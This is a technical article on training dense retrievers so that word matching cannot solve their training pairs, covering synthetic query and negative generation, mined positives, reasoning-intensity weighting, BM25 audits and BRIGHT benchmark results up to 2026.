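Shared words are often good evidence of relevance. A person who searches for an error code, a drug or a surname usually wants documents that contain it, and a retriever that treats similar names as interchangeable will return the wrong documents. *Salient Phrase Aware Dense Retrieval* (Chen, Lakhotia and colleagues, 2021) gives the example "Who plays Thoros of Myr in Game of Thrones?" BM25 matches the rare name, while DPR misses it.

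Ram and colleagues trace such failures to words that get lost when a retriever compresses a passage into one vector. For a passage about a man named Michael Jack, "michael" was not among the words most strongly represented in the vector, although it was in the title. So the same retriever can give too much weight to the shared words that its vectors capture and too little to rare names. They added information about individual words back into the vectors, which raised a stronger retriever's average BEIR score from 43.1 to 44.1.

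Chen and colleagues trained a second retriever to imitate BM25 and joined its vectors to DPR's. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the share of questions with an answer in the first 20 passages rose from 78.3% to 82.2%. Joining two ordinary DPR models gave only 79.8%, so most of the gain came from better word matching, not the longer vectors.

Their results also show that the value of word matching depends heavily on where the questions come from. On Natural Questions, BM25 found an answer for 62.9% of questions, and a version of DPR trained on several data sets found one for 79.5%. On SQuAD, whose questions people wrote while looking at the passage, BM25 found an answer for 71.1% and DPR for only 52.0%, though part of this difference is probably because DPR had not trained on SQuAD. Human writers who can see the answer thus seem to produce the same kind of word overlap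 as language models do.

A developer can check for both kinds of failure. *Are We There Yet?* (Hofstätter, Craswell and colleagues, 2022) proposes comparing a dense retriever with a word-matching system on specific groups of queries as well as on average. One group contains queries with rare words, where a dense retriever may miss an exact name, and another contains queries whose top results share few words with them, where it may return something unrelated. A significant loss in any group would count against the dense retriever. In their own web-search test, the researchers were surprised to find that good dense retrievers passed these checks, so such models do not inevitably miss rare terms.

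## Building query and document pairs that word matching cannot solve

Developers can keep word matching from solving most training pairs by rewriting the query, choosing different negatives, replacing the positive, or giving more weight to difficult examples.

Much of the evidence for these remedies comes from one benchmark, *BRIGHT*, by Su, Yen and colleagues. It contains 1,385 real questions from internet forums, programming exercises and maths competitions. A relevant document might be a web page linked in a forum answer, or a theorem that solves the problem, and it may share few words with the question. BM25 averages an nDCG@10 of only 14.5 out of 100 across the benchmark's 12 sets.

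### Queries that avoid the document's words

Shao, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonIR*, had Llama 3.1 70B write difficult questions from documents with educational content. The prompt tells the model to identify the document's field, its key concepts and the usual ways of solving problems in that field. The model then writes a question with a complete scenario. The question has to make sense to somebody who has never seen the document, and recalling a single fact must not be enough to answer it. For the basil passage, the result might be (this example is invented):

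> My kitchen herbs get a full cup every morning, yet the foliage keeps losing its colour. What should I change first?

This question shares no content words with the passage, though the prompt doesn't guarantee that. The prompt rules out terms that only make sense with the document at hand, but it also calls for the field's terminology, so a question containing "overwatering" would be acceptable.

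For long pairs, a separate prompt has the model write both the query and its positive document, often with hundreds of words each. This prompt does include an instruction to avoid sharing many words between the two texts, "otherwise the task would be too easy."

To test the hard questions, the researchers also generated plain ones from the same kind of documents. The prompt for the plain questions asked only that the document help to answer them. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on public search data plus different generated sets. The table shows nDCG@10 on BRIGHT, with group averages calculated from the individual scores.

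| Generated data added | Forum questions (7 sets) | Coding (2) | Maths (3) | All 12 sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.5 | 18.4 | 16.2 | 19.6 |
| Hard questions | 20.6 | 19.7 | 22.5 | 20.9 |
| Long pairs | 24.5 | 23.4 | 19.8 | 23.2 |
| Long pairs and plain questions | 25.5 | 18.8 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| Long pairs and hard questions | 24.8 | 22.8 | 24.6 | 24.4 |

Replacing the plain questions with hard ones raised the overall average by 2.1 points, but all the gain came from maths and coding. In maths, the right document can be another problem that uses the same theorem, and the two problems may share hardly any words. On the forum questions, the version with plain questions did slightly better, so the experiment is weak evidence that hard questions help a retriever with people's everyday questions.

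*OBLIQ-IR* restricts the wording more strictly. Its generator, Qwen3.6 27B, first describes something the document doesn't state openly, such as the attitude behind a tweet about a war, the reasoning technique in a maths problem, an author's style, or the course of an exchange in a congressional hearing. In a second prompt, it receives the document and this description and writes a query. For tweets, the prompt forbids rare words, names, dates and distinctive phrases. For hearings, the query must read like somebody's vague memory of the exchange, without names, dates, committees or verbatim phrases.

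A model may ignore such instructions, so the researchers measured the share of each query's content words that also occur in its source document, and how often a query reveals a name or year from that document. They made the same measurements on the queries in OBLIQ-Bench, the benchmark they were training for.

| Documents | Shared words: generated | Shared words: benchmark | Leaked names or years: generated | Leaked names or years: benchmark |
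|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tweets | 3.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Maths problems | 9.7% | 8.1% | 5.7% | 9.1% |
| Literary prose | 10.5% | 10.6% | 3.0% | 50.9% |
| Congressional hearings | 35.9% | 10.2% | 6.4% | 9.8% |

(The 50.9% is high because the benchmark's queries for prose are themselves excerpts by the same author.)

The generator mostly followed the ban on names, but for hearings, more than a third of the content words in its queries also appeared in the passage, although the prompt required entirely different vocabulary. Some overlap is hard to avoid because long passages contain many common words, but the overlap for the benchmark's own queries is only 10.2%. Checking only for leaked names would have missed this problem.

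The negatives may offset some of the effect of the remaining overlap. *OBLIQ-IR* finds four negatives for each query with BM25, which favours documents that share the query's words. If the positive contains 10% of the query's words and a negative contains 30%, the loss in the overlap-only model from the previous section would be about 10, so training would push the retriever away from word matching.

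Even without reranking, the trained retriever did well on two tasks where BM25 scored almost zero. A version trained without extra style data scored 15.8 on tweets and 19.6 on hearings, slightly ahead of a search agent built on GPT-5.2 (14.1 and 18.3). The benchmark's queries for hearings share few words with the right passage, so the retriever must have learned more than word matching, despite the word overlap in its training data.

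The contribution of the special prompts is less clear. The results tables don't include the starting model without this training, and the researchers didn't compare their prompts with a simple request for hard queries. They also designed the prompts around the benchmark's kinds of queries, so the results don't show how well the method would work on other indirect searches.

### Hard negatives written in a separate turn

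BM25 finds negatives with little compute, but Shao and colleagues argue that mining them with BM25 or any other retriever works poorly for questions that require reasoning. Existing retrievers perform badly on such questions, so their top results may not be difficult negatives. Many documents can also help with a hard question without answering it directly, which makes a supposed negative more likely to be useful. And the generator writes the question without access to the rest of the collection, so the negatives may include a document that fits the question better than the source document does.

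They therefore have the model write the negatives. When they asked for the query and the negative together, the negatives were often short and easy. So they first get a finished query and its positive, then show both to the model in a separate turn and ask for a misleading document of at least 300 words. The model can then tailor the negative to that query.

The prompt for these negatives is somewhat contradictory. It asks for "superficial lexical overlapping" but also tells the model to avoid substantial overlap, on the grounds that it would make the task too easy. Overlap between the query and the positive does make the task easier, but overlap between the query and the negative makes it harder. A developer adapting the prompt should ask for a negative that reuses the query's important words but doesn't help.

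As in Sinha's experiment, the retriever might also learn to reject machine-written text, because the hard-question data pairs real documents as positives with model-written negatives. In the long pairs, a model wrote both the positives and the negatives. This difference might be one reason the long pairs raised the BRIGHT average by 3.6 points and the hard questions alone raised it by only 1.3, although the two sets also differ in size and length. Shao and colleagues suggest instead that the hard questions are too difficult to learn from without the long pairs. Their ablations don't compare written and mined negatives, so they justify writing negatives mainly by argument and by what they observed during development.

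### Positives other than the source document

Changing the query and the negatives still leaves a positive from which the generator wrote the query. Chen, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonEmbed*, see this as the main weakness of earlier generated search data. They call it triviality: the connection between a query and its source document is often so direct that similar terms or shared keywords reveal it. Their remedy, ReMixer, doesn't use the source document as a positive at all. It has three stages:

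1. **Query generation.** Qwen2.5 72B writes a query from a document, such as a forum post that an expert could answer with the help of the document's concepts. The prompt also sets a random length, from under 100 words to at least 500, and a level of education.
2. **Candidate mining.** An existing retriever finds the 100 most similar documents in the collection, leaving out the source document.
3. **Relevance labelling.** A language model analyses the query and each candidate, then rates the candidate's relevance from 1 to 5. Ratings of 3 or more make it a positive, and lower ratings make it a hard negative.

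For the invented question about kitchen herbs, the pipeline would leave out the basil passage. The retriever might instead find a passage on how waterlogged roots stop taking up nutrients, and the labelling model might give it a 4. Nobody wrote the question from this passage, so any words they share come from the subject.

Labelling takes the most compute, because 95,960 queries with 100 candidates each require about 9.6 million judgments. To reduce the compute needed, Chen and colleagues had a large model, Qwen3 235B, judge 60,000 pairs and trained Qwen3 8B to imitate it. They dropped the roughly 15% of queries that had no relevant document among their candidates. The remaining 81,659 queries had an average of 12 positives and 86 negatives each.

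*OBLIQ-IR* used a similar idea for literary style. Generated queries alone had produced a score of only 9.6. The researchers instead described the style of one passage in the query and used a different passage as the positive, chosen because a model trained to recognise authors rated the two as similar. Adding 5,000 such pairs raised the score to 21.1, even though only about 45% of the pairs the researchers could check were by the same author. When they chose the other passage at random, the score fell to 0.1. Adding many more of the model-matched pairs raised the style score further but lowered the score on hearings.

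### How much the source document explains

Chen and colleagues tested their choice of positives by training Qwen3 8B on four versions of the data and measuring nDCG@10 on BRIGHT. The last row shows the same model trained only on MS MARCO, before any training on the generated data.

| Positive | Hard negatives | BRIGHT |
|---|---|---|
| Mined documents labelled relevant | Mined documents labelled irrelevant | 37.1 |
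| Source document | Mined documents without labels | 16.1 |
| Source document | Mined documents labelled irrelevant | 14.5 |
| Source document, if labelled relevant | Mined documents labelled irrelevant | 22.1 |
| MS MARCO only | – | 18.7 |

The usual procedure, which treats the source document as a positive without checking it, made the retriever worse than before. Gwon and colleagues had found that source documents worked well as positives on ordinary search collections. The result differs on BRIGHT because its questions are longer and less direct, and ReMixer's prompts are designed to produce questions of that kind.

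The rise from 14.5 to 22.1 suggests that wrong labels were a serious problem, apart from any effect of word overlap. The only change was to drop queries whose source document the labelling model had rated irrelevant. The remaining positives were still source documents, so shared words can't explain the 7.6-point gain. The prompt asks for a question that goes beyond the document, and the generator apparently often wrote one that the document didn't help answer. Assuming that the source document is relevant therefore becomes riskier as prompts get better at avoiding obvious questions.

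The labelling model's quality matters for the mined documents too. The score fell from 37.1 to 32.4 when the researchers used Qwen3 8B without training it on the larger model's judgments, and to 35.0 when the trained version gave ratings without reasoning first. Part of ReMixer's success therefore comes from passing a large model's relevance judgments on to a small retriever. But the weakest labels for mined documents still gave a much better result than checked source documents.

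That leaves a gap of 15 points between checked source documents and mined ones. Lower overlap may account for much of it, but the two versions also differ in the number of positives. With 12 positives for each query, there are about 980,000 possible pairs, though most were probably never used because training lasted one epoch and used one positive at a time. However, the same document could be the positive for several quite different queries, and Feng and colleagues found that this can help by itself. A version with a single mined positive for each query would show how much the number of positives matters.

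The amount of data is a less likely explanation. With only 10,200 queries and mined positives, the retriever scored 33.1, well above the result for checked source documents. The paper doesn't report how many queries passed the relevance check, but the check would have had to remove a large share of them to explain the difference.

Chen and colleagues also didn't measure how many words the queries share with either kind of positive. The retriever that searched for candidates may favour shared words, so the mined positives could overlap with the queries more than expected. Counting the shared content words, as *OBLIQ-IR* does, would test the diagnosis directly.

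Removing relevant documents from the negatives should have helped, but it lowered the score from 16.1 to 14.5. The researchers don't explain why. The drop is a reason not to read much into differences of a point or two, and it suggests that false negatives weren't the main problem with the source-document versions.

### Does the gain carry over to other collections?

The generated queries came from BRIGHT's own document collections, and the prompts imitated BRIGHT's question types. The retriever thus practised on the kind of search that the benchmark tests. This can't explain the differences between the versions with generated data, since all of them used the same collections. It does make the comparison with the MS MARCO model, or with most other retrievers, less fair. (Shao and colleagues also took seed documents from BRIGHT's collections.)

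To prevent leakage, Chen and colleagues removed the documents that are correct answers to BRIGHT's test questions before generating the queries. But their pipeline diagram shows the search for candidates running on the original collections, so some of the removed documents may have appeared in training as positives or negatives for other queries. The researchers also compared the wording of the test questions and generated queries. The highest similarity was 0.46, where 1 is a perfect match, and they concluded that no test data had leaked. This kind of check finds copied questions but can miss paraphrases.

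R2MED, a benchmark of eight medical search tasks, is a better test. The table shows the average nDCG@10 for each group of tasks, calculated from the individual task scores. All three models build on Qwen3 8B, and Qwen3-Embedding is a general retriever trained on far more data. ReasonEmbed's scores include the effect of the reweighting described below, which adds less than a point to its overall average.

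| Tasks | MS MARCO only | Qwen3-Embedding | ReasonEmbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum questions (3) | 31.5 | 39.4 | 62.7 |
| Evidence for exam questions and patient cases (3) | 15.6 | 31.6 | 33.4 |
| Similar patient cases (2) | 26.0 | 30.4 | 28.6 |
| All eight tasks | 24.2 | 34.2 | 43.2 |

The average supports the claim that the training carries over to new material. But most of the advantage comes from questions about biology, bioinformatics and medicine written as forum posts, which is also the most common type in BRIGHT. One of these tasks uses the same instruction as BRIGHT's biology set. For finding evidence, ReasonEmbed more than doubled the MS MARCO model's score but beat Qwen3-Embedding by less than two points. For finding similar patient cases, it barely improved on the MS MARCO model and did worse than Qwen3-Embedding.

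So the gains on BRIGHT come from more than exposure to its documents, but they depend heavily on the type of search. A developer who wants a retriever to find similar patient cases should generate queries for that task rather than rely on forum-style questions.

### Weighting examples by reasoning intensity

Even carefully built data contains some pairs that word matching can solve. Instead of deleting them, Chen and colleagues give them less weight. Their method, Redapter, compares the retriever's loss on the original query with its loss on a version that a language model has expanded by reasoning. For each query $q$, GPT-4.1-mini identifies the underlying problem, considers what information would help, and drafts an answer. The resulting text is $q'$. The example's reasoning intensity is

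$$\text{RI}=\min\left(\frac{L(q)}{L(q')},\,5\right)$$

where $L$ is the contrastive loss with the same positive and negatives. If reasoning makes the positive much easier to find, $L(q')$ is small and the ratio is large. If the original query was already good enough, the two losses are similar and the ratio is close to 1.

Suppose the losses are 1.2 without reasoning and 0.4 with it. The reasoning intensity is 1.2/0.4, or 3. A second example has a loss of 0.3 both times, so its intensity is 1. Within a batch, each example's weight is its intensity divided by the sum of all intensities. If these two were the whole batch, their weights would be 0.75 and 0.25, and the total loss would be

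$$0.75\times1.2+0.25\times0.3=0.975$$

The first example contributes 92% of this total, compared with 80% under equal weights.

The ratio also separates examples that are hard because they need reasoning from examples that are hard because they are mislabelled. If an example has a high loss because its positive is wrongly labelled, reasoning about the query won't make the wrong document easier to find. The losses with and without reasoning might both be 4.0, giving an intensity of only 1. A method that simply gave more weight to examples with high losses would increase the influence of this error.

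The cap of 5 is needed because the ratio can become very large when $L(q')$ is close to zero. Losses of 0.01 and 0.0001 would give a ratio of 100, even though the retriever has already learned the example. The cap reduces the weight to 5, and the example has little effect because its loss is tiny.

Reasoning intensity is probably related to lexical overlap, though it doesn't measure it directly. On the BRIGHT leaderboard, BM25's score rises from 14.5 to 27.0 when GPT-4 reasons about the questions first. BM25 can only match words, so the reasoning must have added words that occur in the relevant documents. The original queries in examples with high reasoning intensity therefore probably often lack the document's vocabulary.

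The method brought a small but fairly consistent improvement. Scores on BRIGHT rose from 37.1 to 38.1 with Qwen3 8B, from 35.3 to 37.1 with Qwen3 4B and from 34.9 to 36.2 with Llama 3.1 8B. All three models also improved by about 1 point on R2MED. But the improvement depends on the quality of the expanded queries. When Qwen3 4B wrote them instead of GPT-4.1-mini, the 8B retriever scored 36.5, slightly less than without reweighting. The method also needs one extra language model call per training query, which can be made before training starts. Fixing the positives is a better first step for a developer with a limited budget.

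### Auditing the pairs with BM25

A developer can check whether any of these changes has worked before training a retriever. Shao and colleagues use BM25's error rate, the share of examples in which BM25 scores the hard negative above the positive:

$$\text{error rate}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{BM25}(q_i,d_i^-)>\text{BM25}(q_i,d_i^+)\right]$$

The term in bold is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For the original basil query, BM25 scores the basil passage above the lemon-tree passage, so the term is 0. For the query "why is my herb plant going pale" with the invented negative "Lavender is a herb with pale leaves," BM25 scores the lavender sentence higher because it contains "herb" and "pale", so the term is 1.

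An error rate near zero means word matching solves almost the whole set. At 50%, BM25 does no better than chance, and above 50%, word overlap favors the wrong document more often than the right one. The check requires no language model and takes little enough compute to run on the entire data set.

Shao and colleagues measured BM25's error rate on 100,000 examples of each kind of training data, then repeated the test with GritLM-7B, a retriever that is good at matching by meaning. The set with hard questions was much more difficult than the others, while GritLM-7B solved most of the public data. The second test is useful because BM25 can fail on an example that is easy for a good retriever, for instance when the positive is a simple paraphrase of the query.

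The error rate depends on the negatives as much as on the positives, so developers should compare data sets that have the same kind of negatives. Random negatives would make almost any set look easy, while negatives mined with BM25 would make it look hard. Wrong labels also raise the error rate, because BM25 is likely to reject a positive that has nothing to do with the query. Developers should therefore have a person or a strong model judge the relevance of a sample of the pairs. ReMixer's source-document experiment shows what can happen without this check.

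A higher error rate also doesn't guarantee a better retriever. The hard questions were the most difficult set in the audit but added less to the BRIGHT score than the long pairs. None of these papers tests for the ideal rate, which is probably well below 100%, since a retriever still has to learn when an exact match is good evidence.

### BRIGHT scores in late 2026

Scores on BRIGHT have risen quickly, but most of the highest ones come from systems that do more than compare a question's vector with those of the documents. The best score on the leaderboard was 40.3 in June 2025. By the end of August it was about 46, according to *Lighting the Way for BRIGHT* (2025). *INF-X-Retriever* then took the lead with 63.4, a record dated December 2025 in the model card for infly's *inf-retriever-v1-pro*. It was still first in March 2026, according to *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (2026), an October paper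 whose own search agent came second with 50.9. In July, *A New Role for Relevance* (2026) reported 53.4 for another agent, which used GPT-5.4-mini.

The best results are much lower for a single retriever working with the original questions. The highest score in the sources here is ReasonEmbed's 38.1, and *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) lists a smaller version of ReasonEmbed at 37.1. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) independently reproduced the scores of several older retrievers almost exactly, but its 14 models don't include ReasonEmbed.

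The leading system gains most of its advantage by reducing a long question to its underlying intent before running an ordinary vector search. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) reports that INF-Retriever-Pro, apparently the retriever inside this system, scores only 26.3 on the original questions, well below ReasonEmbed. Better training pairs and better queries at search time are therefore separate ways to deal with missing vocabulary.

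Better search agents can also make the choice of retriever less important. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, the difference between strong and weak retrievers shrank by 57% on average when an agent ran the searches. Training methods are still improving. In *Learning to Retrieve via Reinforcement Learning in Embedding Space*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) used fewer than 5,000 queries to train existing retrievers directly for better rankings, and got higher BRIGHT scores than with the usual contrastive loss on the same data.

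*Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* criticises the benchmark for labelling too few of the documents that could help with a question, so a retriever may lose points for finding a useful document that has no label. Leaderboard scores also leave out how long each search takes. On *OBLIQ-IR*'s style task, a vector search took about 48 milliseconds, while the GPT-5.2 agent from that same benchmark takes 20 to 40 seconds per query.
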